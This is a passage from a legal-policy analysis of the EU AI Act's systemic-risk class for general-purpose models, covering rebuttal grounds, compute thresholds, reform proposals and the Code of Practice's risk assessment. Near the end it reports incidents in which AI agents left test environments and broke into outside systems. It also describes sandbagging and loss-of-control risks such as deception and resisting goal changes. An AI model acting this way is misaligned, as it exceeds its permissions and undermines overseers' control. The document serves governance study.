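Article 52(2) requires that a model present no systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". The Guidelines give no example of such characteristics, and Hacker and colleagues give only guardrails, so any further grounds are inferences from the Act's wording. There should be some, because the Court of Justice generally avoids readings that deprive a provision of its effect. If safeguards never counted and the only successful argument were a lack of capabilities, the words "although it meets that requirement" would have no effect.

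The provider's task is demanding because one remaining systemic risk is enough to keep the model in the class. A company that proves its model is useless to hackers still has to address biological weapons, large-scale manipulation and every other serious candidate risk. But a danger counts as a systemic risk only if it meets all the conditions in Article 3(65), so for each danger the provider needs to show only that one condition fails.

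Some characteristics that a maker might cite to argue that its model presents no systemic risk are about capability. For example, the maker of a very large video generator could point out that its model does little except produce video. The European Commission notes in the Guidelines that image and video models typically have a narrower range of capabilities than models that generate language. The natural conclusion is that the video generator lacks high-impact capabilities, so its maker would not need to argue about risk.

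A better candidate is a model that matches the frontier overall but lacks the abilities that make frontier models dangerous, like the model with a gap in virology. A workable test for distinguishing such a model from one with a safeguard would be whether the dangerous ability is absent or only blocked. A model that could explain how to make a virus more infectious but refuses has the ability, while one that never learned the necessary biology lacks it, regardless of why the provider left the material out of the training data.

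A user might restore a missing ability, though, by connecting the model to a search engine or training it further on the missing material. General skills also carry over into dangerous fields. For example, a model that writes excellent software will often be good at finding flaws in other people's software. The provider would have to show that the model still lacks the ability under realistic conditions of use.

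Another possible ground is that the model is no more dangerous than older, less advanced models. This depends on what it means for a risk to be "specific to" high-impact capabilities, and Hacker and colleagues set out three possibilities:

- The *type* of risk exists only in the most advanced models. This would exclude many dangers, since older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation.
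- The *level* of risk is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in less advanced ones.
- The risk comes from capabilities that the most advanced models have but may share with others, such as producing text. This would bring in more everyday problems, including false statements and discrimination on a large scale.

They conclude that the test based on the level of risk prevails, although they would prefer a more open one. The prevailing test fits the definition of risk in Article 3(2), and recital 110 describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities.

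If this test applied to Article 52(2), a provider could argue that its model adds little danger. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of carrying out an attack with the help of an older model. Most frontier models raise the chance to 6%, but this provider's model raises it only to 2.1%. If the harm would be equally severe in each case, the other models triple the risk, while this one increases it by a twentieth. The provider could then claim that its model does not present a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. Showing that its rivals' best models are just as dangerous would not help the provider, because the test compares its model with less advanced ones.

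This is probably the strongest remaining ground, since it comes from the definition of systemic risk and does not depend on safeguards. It would still be hard to prove. Vanschoren describes safety benchmarks, which test directly for harmful outputs and behaviour, as fairly mature for cybersecurity but at an early stage for harmful manipulation. He also warns that fixed benchmarks may miss unforeseen and complex harms. A good result is therefore better evidence about the dangers a test covers than about any others. Before training, a provider would have even less evidence and would need to forecast the results from smaller or earlier models.

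A provider might be able to argue that its model's reach is too small for some dangers to become systemic risks. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another external study for the Joint Research Centre, starts from the Act's assumption that systemic risks grow with a model's reach. It gives the example of biases, which become a systemic risk when many people use the model. A company that sold its model only to a few dozen engineering firms could argue that any bias in it would not affect society as a whole.

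But under Article 3(65), a risk can have a significant impact through foreseeable harm to public health or security as well as through the model's reach, and a single customer could cause some of the worst harm. The number of customers also describes the provider's business more than the model, and it can change quickly. The provider could not easily deny that dangers can spread across the value chain, because a general-purpose model is by definition one that companies can build into a variety of products. A provider would probably have to combine several grounds, arguing that the model's reach is too small for the dangers that depend on wide use and that it lacks the abilities needed for those that one person could cause.

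## The view that the law should separate the two ideas

Hacker and colleagues also want legislators to rewrite the Act, however a court would read it today. They think it is a conceptual error for Article 3(65) to define systemic risk as "specific to" high-impact capabilities. In their view, a smaller or older model can also do serious damage, which can spread just as widely through the products that other companies build on it. They would use "systemic risk" for any danger of this kind, whatever model causes it. Legislators would then decide separately, and openly as a matter of policy, which companies must meet the obligations in Article 55.

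Other laws already make this distinction. Many countries exempt small companies from compulsory audits because legislators decided that the audits would cost more than they were worth. People don't take the exemption as proof that these companies' accounts are accurate.

### What the reform would change

Hacker and colleagues suggest several thresholds that could limit the scope of Article 55:

- a minimum amount of training compute;
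- a minimum level of capability on benchmarks;
- a release date after a specified point;
- the size of the provider.

They give practical reasons for such limits. A threshold can spare small and medium-sized companies a disproportionate burden, make clear who is covered, and let supervisors concentrate on the most likely sources of danger. None of these reasons depends on models below the threshold being safe.

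Each threshold would have a different drawback. One based on company size would exempt start-ups, but a start-up can release a dangerous model. One based on release date would be easy to check, but it would permanently exempt older models, however many people used them. One based on capability would track the danger more closely, but someone would have to choose the benchmarks and keep them up to date.

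Hacker and colleagues would also widen the definition by dropping both the link to the most advanced models and the requirement of a significant impact on the EU market. The definition would then cover serious harm, actual or foreseeable, to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if that harm can spread at scale across the value chain.

This would add work for companies that are already covered. Under the present definition, the provider of a frontier model can argue that a danger is not systemic because older models pose it to the same degree. Under the new one, the provider would have to assess that danger too. Hacker and colleagues want this result, but describing the reform as tidier drafting understates the work it would add.

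They object that the present text implies only the most advanced models can be dangerous. The European Commission comes close to saying so in paragraph 5 of the Guidelines, where it describes systemic risks as specific to the most advanced general-purpose models. A defender of the Act could answer that a legal definition may give a phrase a narrow meaning without denying that other dangers exist, and that the Act deals with many of those through its rules on high-risk AI systems. But Hacker and colleagues point out that many ordinary uses of chatbots also fall outside the high-risk rules, so the Act may not address a danger that the definition leaves out.

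### When newer models overtake an old one

Article 3(64) compares each model with the most advanced ones, so a competitor's release can change a model's legal position while the model itself stays the same. Hacker and colleagues call this the "moving target problem".

A model can remain as dangerous as it was at release even after it no longer matches the most advanced models. For example, a provider might train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and release it in 2026, when it is among the best available. Hospitals and banks build it into their software, and ten million people use it. By 2028, several rivals have released much better models, but the same hospitals, banks and people still use the old one, and it can still give an attacker the same help with breaking into a computer network.

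Under paragraph 38 of the Guidelines, the required level of capability changes as the most advanced models do, so an old model would seem to lose its high-impact capabilities in the legal sense. Article 51(1)(a) also uses the present tense, covering a model that "has" such capabilities.

Other parts of the Guidelines suggest that the model would stay in the class. The Commission judges a model as of its notification, which was in 2026 for this model, and under paragraph 24 the provider's duties last as long as the model is in use. The presumption based on compute also continues, because a model's training compute never goes down.

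The Act gives the provider no clear way to remove its model from the class. The provider could contest the classification only when it notified the Commission in 2026. Reassessment is available only for models designated under Article 52(4), so a company that waited for the Commission to designate its model can request reassessment after six months, while one that notified on its own initiative has no equivalent right. The provider could ask the Commission to remove the model from the public list, which Article 52(6) requires the Commission to keep up to date. Or it could decide for itself that the model had left the class and stop doing the work the class requires, at the risk of a fine.

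Hacker and colleagues assume that models lose their classification when newer ones overtake them. If they are right, the public loses protection against a danger that has not changed. If overtaken models stay classified, another company could notify the Commission of an equally capable model in 2028 and argue that it should not be classified because it trails the frontier. If the Commission agreed, two equally dangerous models would be on the market, but only the older one's provider would have duties under Article 55.

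A slowdown in progress would also cause a problem. If a dozen companies reached roughly the same level and stayed there, it would be unclear under the Act how many of their models counted as "most advanced". A threshold that did not depend on rivals' models would avoid both problems, although legislators would have to revise it from time to time.

### How the Digital Services Act divides the work

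The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, already keeps scope and danger in separate articles. Article 33 covers platforms and search engines with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 then lists the systemic risks that these companies must assess:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
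- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being.

A platform with 44 million users can also spread lies about an election. Article 34 does not require it to assess that risk, but the number of users does not determine whether a lie is harmful. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the capability level that helps to select the models is also part of the definition of the risk.

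The DSA largely avoids the moving-target problem because a platform's own user numbers determine whether the law covers it, regardless of how much its rivals grow. Article 33(5) also requires the Commission to end a designation once a platform has stayed below 45 million users for a full year.

However, a user count would be a poor substitute for the compute threshold. A model has no users before its release, so a regulator relying on user counts could not act until after that point. One malicious user may also be enough to cause a disaster. As Hacker and colleagues observe, the DSA addresses how risks spread among a platform's users, while the AI Act addresses how they spread from a model into the products built on it. A provider may not know how many people use its model through another company's app.

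In a study of models' reach for the Joint Research Centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose using reach alongside compute, capabilities and safety benchmarks. This would help to catch widely used models that fall short of the frontier.

The DSA lists systemic risks but has no general definition of the term, a weakness that reformers would do well not to copy. Hacker and colleagues report the criticism that this leaves the meaning open to political pressure and to negotiation with the platforms. Their own proposal for the AI Act keeps a definition, so legislators could separate classification from risk assessment, as the DSA does, and still define systemic risk.

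### Compute as a first filter

Research on compute thresholds mostly supports a limited use of them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) treats a threshold as an "initial filter" that identifies models for closer examination. Crossing the threshold does not prove that a model is dangerous, so the closer examination determines which safeguards it needs.

A year later, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gave much the same justification, that AI laws use compute mainly because it is an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. The paper also examines ways around such rules, such as spending less compute on training and more on each answer, which can make up for some of the lost ability without adding to the training total.

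Heim also co-wrote a study for the Joint Research Centre, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), which has the same main title as his earlier paper. He and his colleagues recommend using the threshold to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, and raising it to 10^26 FLOP because the present figure also captures earlier generations of models that probably pose no systemic risks. Their recommendations do not represent the Commission's position.

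A regulator who infers danger from compute assumes that more compute brings more capability and that more capability brings more risk. Erben and colleagues find that the link between compute and capability has weakened. Companies now get large improvements from letting a model reason for longer before it answers, training it on data that other models have generated, and having models learn by competing against themselves. Erben and colleagues also write that the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk "remains poorly understood". This favours the reformers, since a compute threshold that rests on two uncertain assumptions is easier to defend as a policy choice than as a finding of risk.

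It is also uncertain whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. Better training methods are a reason to lower it. If they halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model as capable as one that once took 10^25 FLOP would take only 1.25 × 10^24 three years later, and the presumption would no longer cover it. But Erben and colleagues also see reasons to raise the threshold. Regulators can examine only a limited number of models, and an ability may become less dangerous as society learns to defend itself.

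Which reason should prevail depends on what the threshold is for. A regulator who wants to spot new abilities early should raise the threshold as the frontier advances. One who wants to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability should lower it as that ability takes less compute to produce. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities fits the first aim, while the reformers' definition of systemic risk fits the second. Separating the two ideas would let legislators pursue the first aim through Article 55 without suggesting that they had achieved the second.

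### How many models exceed 10^25 FLOP?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the development of AI, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models with an estimated training compute of at least 10^25 FLOP. It lists another 22 that are probably below that threshold, but it cannot rule them out confidently. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the number in late 2026 is at least 33 and probably much higher.

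Epoch AI counts models worldwide, whether or not their providers offer them in the EU, and often has to estimate compute from benchmark scores, so its count is not a list of the systemic-risk class. In tests on models whose compute was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

The list shows that a single threshold groups very different models together. It includes GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and xAI's Grok-3, which used about 22 times as much. Three of the 33 models are video generators.

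It also shows how strongly the choice of threshold affects the size of the class. Epoch AI gives a numerical estimate for 25 of the models, and only two of these, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, exceed 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues mention another option, keeping the threshold at one tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. With Grok-3 as the largest, that would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and six of the 25 would reach it. A change of threshold could therefore shrink the class from 25 models to six or two without any new evidence about their dangers.

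*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, puts the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it once would not be enough, because Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute grew four to five times a year between 2018 and 2024, and at that pace the largest runs grow tenfold in about a year and a half.

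### The case for keeping a simple proxy

Defenders of the compute threshold can reply that no better measure is available when the regulator needs one. Erben and colleagues estimate that one to three weeks before the main training run, a company knows it will pass the threshold. At that point there is no model to test.

Outsiders can also check the figure. Say a company uses 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, for 60 days and gets 40% of their maximum output:

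10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (60 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The company can make a second estimate from the model's size and the amount of training data. With 300 billion parameters and 11.5 trillion tokens, the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token also gives about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the second estimate were 0.8 × 10^25, the regulator would have good reason to ask questions. Erben and colleagues recommend that companies report both estimates and that regulators investigate any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute.

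A company can always stay below the threshold by training less, but under current methods it usually ends up with a weaker model. This makes compute harder to manipulate than a benchmark, where a company could deliberately let its model score badly, but manipulation is still possible. Erben and colleagues warn that any definition of training compute gives companies an incentive to choose designs that comply with it on paper but defeat its purpose. They also doubt that regulators can reliably find undeclared training runs without new legal powers or international agreements.

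These are good reasons to keep compute as a trigger, and the reformers can accept them, since minimum training compute is among the thresholds they suggest. But the ease of measuring compute doesn't justify defining a danger by the capabilities of the most advanced models. The law could define the danger without referring to those capabilities, and a regulator could keep using the same compute threshold to decide who must examine their models.

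### What the Commission could change without new legislation

Under Article 51(3), the Commission can adopt delegated acts to change the thresholds, benchmarks and indicators, as long as the changes keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art. Delegated acts can change only the non-essential elements of a law, as the legal publisher LexisNexis explains in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council would have to make any change to the essential elements.

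| Proposed change | Could a delegated act under Article 51(3) make it? |
|---|---|
| Raise the compute threshold to 10^26 FLOP | Yes |
| Tie the threshold to the largest known training run | Probably, if providers could still work out where it lay |
| Add benchmarks for high-impact capabilities | Yes |
| Exempt small companies or models released before a certain date | No, because neither limit reflects the state of the art in AI |
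| Remove "specific to the high-impact capabilities" from the definition of systemic risk | No, because the definition is in Article 3(65) |
| Give the class a name that does not mention risk | No, because the name runs through Chapter V |
| Give providers of overtaken models a right to reassessment | No, although the Commission could say in its Guidelines that it would consider requests |

The Commission can therefore adjust which models fall within the presumption, but the main part of the reform needs legislation. The Digital Omnibus showed that legislators are willing to amend the Act, but they did not change the definition of systemic risk.

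According to LexisNexis, an internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and gave less priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. If the Commission raises the threshold to 10^26 FLOP before legislators create a way for models to leave the class, a model already in the class that was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP will no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Article 52 does not specify whether its provider could then stop the work that Article 55 requires.

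## How the Code turns membership of the class into risks to assess

The provider of a model in the class has to find out which systemic risks the model poses. Article 55 does not list these risks, but the Code's Safety and Security chapter gives providers a method for identifying them, analysing each one and deciding whether they are acceptable. The Code's term for this work is systemic risk assessment. It starts only after classification, because *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, defines "model" throughout the chapter as "a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk".

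### How a risk gets onto the list

Measure 2.1 contains two tracks. On the open track, a provider builds its own list:

1. It collects risks that its model could pose and that could be systemic. It starts from the five types in Appendix 1.1, which are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
2. It analyses the nature of each risk, using Appendix 1.2, and its sources, using Appendix 1.3.
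3. It decides which of these risks are systemic risks that stem from its model.

Appendix 1.1 also lists examples for the provider to draw on, such as major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. The provider must also consider past incidents, near misses and relevant information from the AI Office or the scientific panel. A warning from the panel can therefore add to a provider's list of risks, as well as help bring a model into the class.

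The sources in Appendix 1.3 include 14 capabilities, such as evading human oversight, and 10 propensities, or behavioral tendencies, such as discriminatory bias. Another 13 concern the model's properties and setting, including its access to tools, its number of users and how easily someone could remove its safeguards. The same capability can be far more dangerous in some settings than in others. For example, a model that can explain how to break into a server might be able to carry out the attack itself if it can run commands.

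On the fixed track, the provider adds the four specified systemic risks in Appendix 1.4, whatever it found on the open track:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model could enable attacks or accidents, for instance by making it much easier for someone to acquire such a weapon or by making the weapon more destructive.
- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in its goals.
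- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** someone could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

When enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission named threats to fundamental rights alongside the four specified risks, Help Net Security reported. Under the Code, a provider considers those threats through the open track, unless they also fall under one of the four. Critics disagree about whether the fixed list is too narrow.

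### The definition becomes a filter for risks

Appendix 1.2.1 of the Code lists three "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk, which repeat the conditions in the Act's definition, Article 3(65). The five types of risk in Appendix 1.1 come from the same definition. On the Commission's reading of the Act, a model can enter the class without anyone applying that definition to it. Under the Code, the provider then applies the definition to each candidate risk.

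Suppose a provider's model runs inside companion apps, where people have long personal conversations with a chatbot, and the provider puts harm to users' mental health on its initial list. The apps reach 20 million people in the EU, so the impact could be significant, and it could spread through many companies' products. It is more difficult to establish that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, which is also a condition.

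Whether the provider keeps the risk on its list depends on which of the three meanings of "specific to" it uses. Hacker and colleagues think the test based on the level of risk prevails. Under that test, the provider might keep the risk if it found that its model is more persuasive than older chatbots and keeps users talking for longer. If older chatbots caused just as much harm, it could remove the risk. Under the broadest test, the risk would probably stay.

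The AI Office can check this reasoning in the Safety and Security Model Report. The provider writes this report before release, describing how it identified the risks and justifying the resulting list.

Appendix 1.2.2 adds six "contributing characteristics". A risk may grow with a model's capabilities or reach, materialise quickly, set off other risks, or be hard to reverse, and a few people may be able to cause disproportionate harm. These characteristics inform the analysis, but a risk can be systemic without having all of them.

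The drafters had already considered the types, nature and sources of systemic risks for the four specified risks when they wrote the Code, so a provider can't remove cyber offence from its list by arguing that older models are just as useful to hackers. That argument could still matter later, when the provider estimates how large the risk is.

A provider that is sure its model can barely program still has to assess cyber offence, but it may not need the most advanced methods. Samwald and colleagues accept in recital (a) of the chapter that a simpler method is enough if it can "conclusively" rule out the risk. The assessment might then be short, but the model would remain in the class afterwards.

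### Cyber offence, from scenario to decision

Suppose another provider's model writes excellent software and can use a computer on its own. Under Measure 2.2, the provider develops scenarios of how the danger could materialise. In one, criminals with modest skills use the model to find flaws in hospital software and write ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. In another, an experienced group uses many copies of the model to attack a power grid. Measure 2.2 requires an "appropriate" number of scenarios but sets no specific minimum.

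The provider then gathers evidence. Measure 3.1 covers information that does not depend on its own model, such as incident databases, interviews with experts and studies of what competing models can do. Measure 3.2 covers tests of the provider's model. For cyber offence, these might include break-in exercises on a simulated network and an uplift study, which compares how well people perform with and without the model's help.

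A weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Appendix 3 therefore requires testers to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the scenario could. If those attackers would connect the model to hacking tools and let it work for hours, a test that allows one short answer isn't enough. Testers must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms during a test. As a guide, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks and methods.

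Appendix 3.5 generally requires qualified, independent external evaluators to test the model as well. If the provider searches early and cannot find any, it may proceed without them, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on an AI Office workshop about the qualifications and independence to expect from these evaluators.

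The evaluators should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, where one exists. The Model Report must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. The Code therefore requires providers to look at the danger both before and after safeguards, which makes it harder for a good filter to hide how dangerous the model is without it.

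Under Measure 3.3, the provider models the path from the model to the harm, and under Measure 3.4 it estimates the probability and severity. The estimate may be a number or a label such as "moderate". Suppose that 40 criminal groups each attempt one serious attack a year, that 2% succeed without the model, and that a successful attack costs €50 million on average. If the model without safeguards raises the success rate to 5%, the expected annual damage rises from €40 million to €100 million:

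40 × 0.02 × €50 million = €40 million

40 × 0.05 × €50 million = €100 million

If safeguards block the model's help for nine groups in ten, the average success rate falls to 2.3% and the expected damage falls to €46 million a year, of which the model adds €6 million.

Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin for errors in such estimates. The tests may have missed some of the model's ability, and attackers may get around the safeguards. If the true success rate with the model's help were 8% and the safeguards stopped only 70% of the groups from getting it, the average success rate would be 3.8%:

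(0.3 × 0.08) + (0.7 × 0.02) = 0.038

The expected damage would be €76 million, so the model would add €36 million. Two moderate errors can therefore make a sixfold difference to the estimated added risk.

### Who decides what is acceptable?

The provider draws the line in its Safety and Security Framework, a document that sets out how it assesses and mitigates systemic risks. For each specified risk, it must define tiers based on the model's capabilities. The tiers have to be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. For cyber offence, a provider might choose these:

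| Tier | What the model can do | Safeguards the provider might require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help a novice use attacks that are already public | Refusals and monitoring for misuse |
| 2 | Find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software | The same, plus full access only for vetted users |
| 3 | Carry out a whole attack on a critical network without human help | No release until new safeguards prove effective |

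The Framework must outline which safeguards each tier would require. It must also include an estimate of when the provider will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. For other systemic risks, the provider may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. Harm to mental health, for example, may not rise in clear steps with a model's abilities.

Under Measure 4.2, the provider may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise, even if the model is already on the market, the provider must take the necessary steps, such as restricting or withdrawing it and adding safeguards, and then repeat the assessment.

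The Code sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, so a provider could choose high tiers and then find that its model had not reached them. The main check is that the provider must explain in the Framework why its tiers keep the risks acceptable. The AI Office can read that explanation and may notice a lax standard, but this alone won't make the standard stricter.

A marginal-risk clause lets a provider judge only the danger that its model adds to what other models already pose. In July 2026 the AI Office told a taskforce of the Code's signatories that providers may use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and under strict conditions, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. Without such a limit, each company could use its rivals' dangerous models to justify releasing its own.

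At the same meeting, the AI Office explained that evidence of how people use a model can be used in several stages of the assessment. Measure 3.5 already requires providers to monitor their models after release. If a provider learned that criminals were using its model in a way none of its scenarios covered, it might have to revise its estimate and the decision based on it.

### Why some models in the class need less work

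Two models in the class can bring very different amounts of work. Appendix 2 relieves the provider of part of the work if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For a given risk, it must meet these conditions:

- The provider foresees no materially different scenario for that risk.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
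- The provider knows of no other difference, such as a weaker safeguard, that would materially increase the risk.

A company makes this comparison separately for each risk. Suppose a company has fully assessed one model and then builds a smaller one with extra training in biology. The smaller model might be similarly safe for cyber offence but not for biological weapons, so the company could skip external evaluation of the first risk but not the second. If the model were similarly safe for every risk on the company's list, the company could also skip the report updates that its most capable models otherwise need at least every six months.

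The provider must identify the model's systemic risks and run the benchmarks before claiming this status, so even a very safe model goes through part of the assessment. If the reference model later loses its own status, the provider has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

A reference model need not have gone through the full assessment itself. Any model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can qualify if the provider knows enough about it and nothing suggests that its risks are unacceptable. This saves work, but the provider may then be comparing a new model with one whose safety nobody has established under the Code.

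The other relief is in Commitment 6, which exempts providers from applying the Code's security measures to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download, probably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. The Code does not specify how to compare models with different strengths. A model that is worse than a downloadable one at almost everything but better at designing proteins might still be worth stealing.

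These reliefs partly address the problem of older models that newer ones have overtaken. Such a model may stay in the class indefinitely, but its provider can stop applying the Code's security measures once someone publishes a better model for download. The provider still has to report serious incidents and watch for new dangers.

### When the Framework is due

Measure 1.1 links a provider's work on risks to the notification that starts classification. The provider must approve its Framework by four weeks after it notifies the Commission or two weeks before it releases the model, whichever comes first. A provider that notifies the Commission on 1 February 2027 and plans a September release has until 1 March. A provider that notifies it three weeks before release has one week.

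The provider then has five business days to give the AI Office access to the unredacted Framework. The Model Report, which covers a particular model, is due by release. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version without delay.

Because the four weeks run from notification, a signatory may need its Framework before Article 55 applies to the model. In the earlier example of a 100-day training run, the model passed the compute threshold on day 44. If the company notified the Commission on the day training began, its Framework would be due four weeks later, more than two weeks before the model reached the threshold.

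Contesting the classification doesn't suspend the deadline either. Measure 1.1 makes no exception for a provider that argues its model presents no systemic risks, so the company would have to finish its Framework while it waited for the Commission's decision.

### What following the Code proves

Samwald and colleagues write in the chapter's objectives that adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. Adherence also does not bring the presumption of conformity, which Article 55(2) reserves for harmonised standards. The law firm UGGC Avocats therefore overstates the benefit in *AI Act* when it expects signatories to gain a "presumption of compliance". The chairs who led the drafting claimed less, calling the chapter "a way of complying" in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website.

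The difference could decide a dispute. Suppose a signatory concludes on the open track that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, and the Commission disagrees. Without the presumption, the signatory has to defend its reasoning with its own records, and the Commission may find that the signatory neglected a risk that Article 55(1) covers.

A company that misses the four-week deadline for its Framework has broken a voluntary commitment, which is not by itself a breach of the Act. To fine the company for failing to manage systemic risks, the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act, though it could use the missed deadline as evidence.

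The security exemption has the same limit. Article 55(1) requires adequate cybersecurity for every model in the class, with no exception for those weaker than another model that can be downloaded. A company that uses the exemption still has this duty under the Act, though it has a good argument that little protection is adequate for such a model.

The Commission has begun to publish guidance on how to read the Code. Its October study, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), interprets Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risks. The study combines a legal analysis with lessons from other safety-critical industries and a checklist. It does not cover the harder judgements in Commitments 2 to 4, such as which risks pass the filter and where to set a tier.

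### The first information requests

The lawyer Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the AI Office's first formal requests for information to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, posted about the Commission's enforcement on LinkedIn the following weekend, which may explain the later date.

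The requests followed several security incidents. In July an agent running on OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but in October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, as Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported.

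Virkkunen described the safety questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know:

- how companies stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model;
- how much access they give to external evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

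Most of these subjects have a direct counterpart in the Code. Commitment 6 covers protection against theft, Appendix 3.5 covers external testing, and Measure 3.5 covers monitoring. Virkkunen's list did not include which risks a company had identified or where it had set its tiers. However, Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, writes that providers of models in the systemic-risk class received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Those questions may well go beyond Virkkunen's list.

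Sources also differ on how many companies received questions. Mondaq and Euractiv report that more than 30 received questions about copyright. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said in October that about 10 companies had received safety questions and about 20 had received copyright questions, so more than 30 was probably the total for both sets. The companies that received the safety questions were those with the most advanced models, and Virkkunen said the Commission had also sent them guidance on how external evaluation should work.

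## The dispute over which risks the Code should require

Apart from the four specified systemic risks, the Code requires a provider to fully assess dangers such as discrimination, false information and loss of privacy only if the provider concludes that they are systemic risks of its own model. Critics think this gives too little weight to the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter, such as privacy and equal treatment.

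Hacker and colleagues describe considerable tension over this question during negotiations on the Code. One side wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers to society. The other wanted equal concern for harms that are more likely to occur "here and now" and to affect many vulnerable people, although providers would find the cost of addressing them harder to predict.

### How six mandatory risks became four

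The independent chairs who led the drafting began with a longer list. In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published in November, they named six risks that signatories would have to treat as systemic:

- cyber offence;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- loss of control;
- the use of models to automate AI research and development;
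- persuasion and manipulation;
- large-scale illegal discrimination.

The chairs added that signatories "may identify further systemic risks" and gave large-scale privacy infringements and major accidents as examples. They also asked readers which risks to add and how to deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

The entry on manipulation covered disinformation, misinformation, loss of trust in the media and even the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". A model that gave millions of students the same shallow answers might have fallen under this entry, even if nobody was trying to manipulate them.

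By December, the list in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had five entries. The chairs had moved automated AI research into the entry on loss of human oversight and narrowed manipulation to large-scale harm specific to high-impact capabilities, such as coordinated campaigns to interfere in elections. Misinformation spread unintentionally no longer had a clear place on the list.

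Discrimination stayed on the list, but the new entry covered only illegal discrimination that arises from a model's own tendencies and excluded intentional misuse. It would cover a model that marked down applicants from one ethnic group without being told to, in software that thousands of employers use, but not an employer that deliberately used a model to reject those applicants. For harms that were not on the list, including privacy infringements and sexual abuse material, the chairs replaced the earlier "may" with a commitment to consider them.

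They also explained how they had chosen the five. Besides the Act's definition and features such as speed and irreversibility, they had applied three practical tests:

- Major international frameworks sufficiently recognise the risk.
- Model providers can meaningfully assess it.
- Existing work has shown that someone can assess at least some aspects of it.

So in December 2024 the chairs thought that large-scale discrimination met these tests well enough to be mandatory. Anyone who defends its later removal by the same tests has to explain what changed.

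The third draft, from March 2025, moved discrimination to a list of risks that signatories could consider, leaving only the current four mandatory. Members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested to Virkkunen that a code of practice should not narrow what legislators had agreed. The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil-society group, also criticised the weaker treatment of fundamental rights.

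In the final text of July 2025, the chairs kept the four but made the process for finding other risks compulsory.

| Version | Mandatory risks | Large-scale discrimination | Other harms to fundamental rights |
|---|---|---|---|
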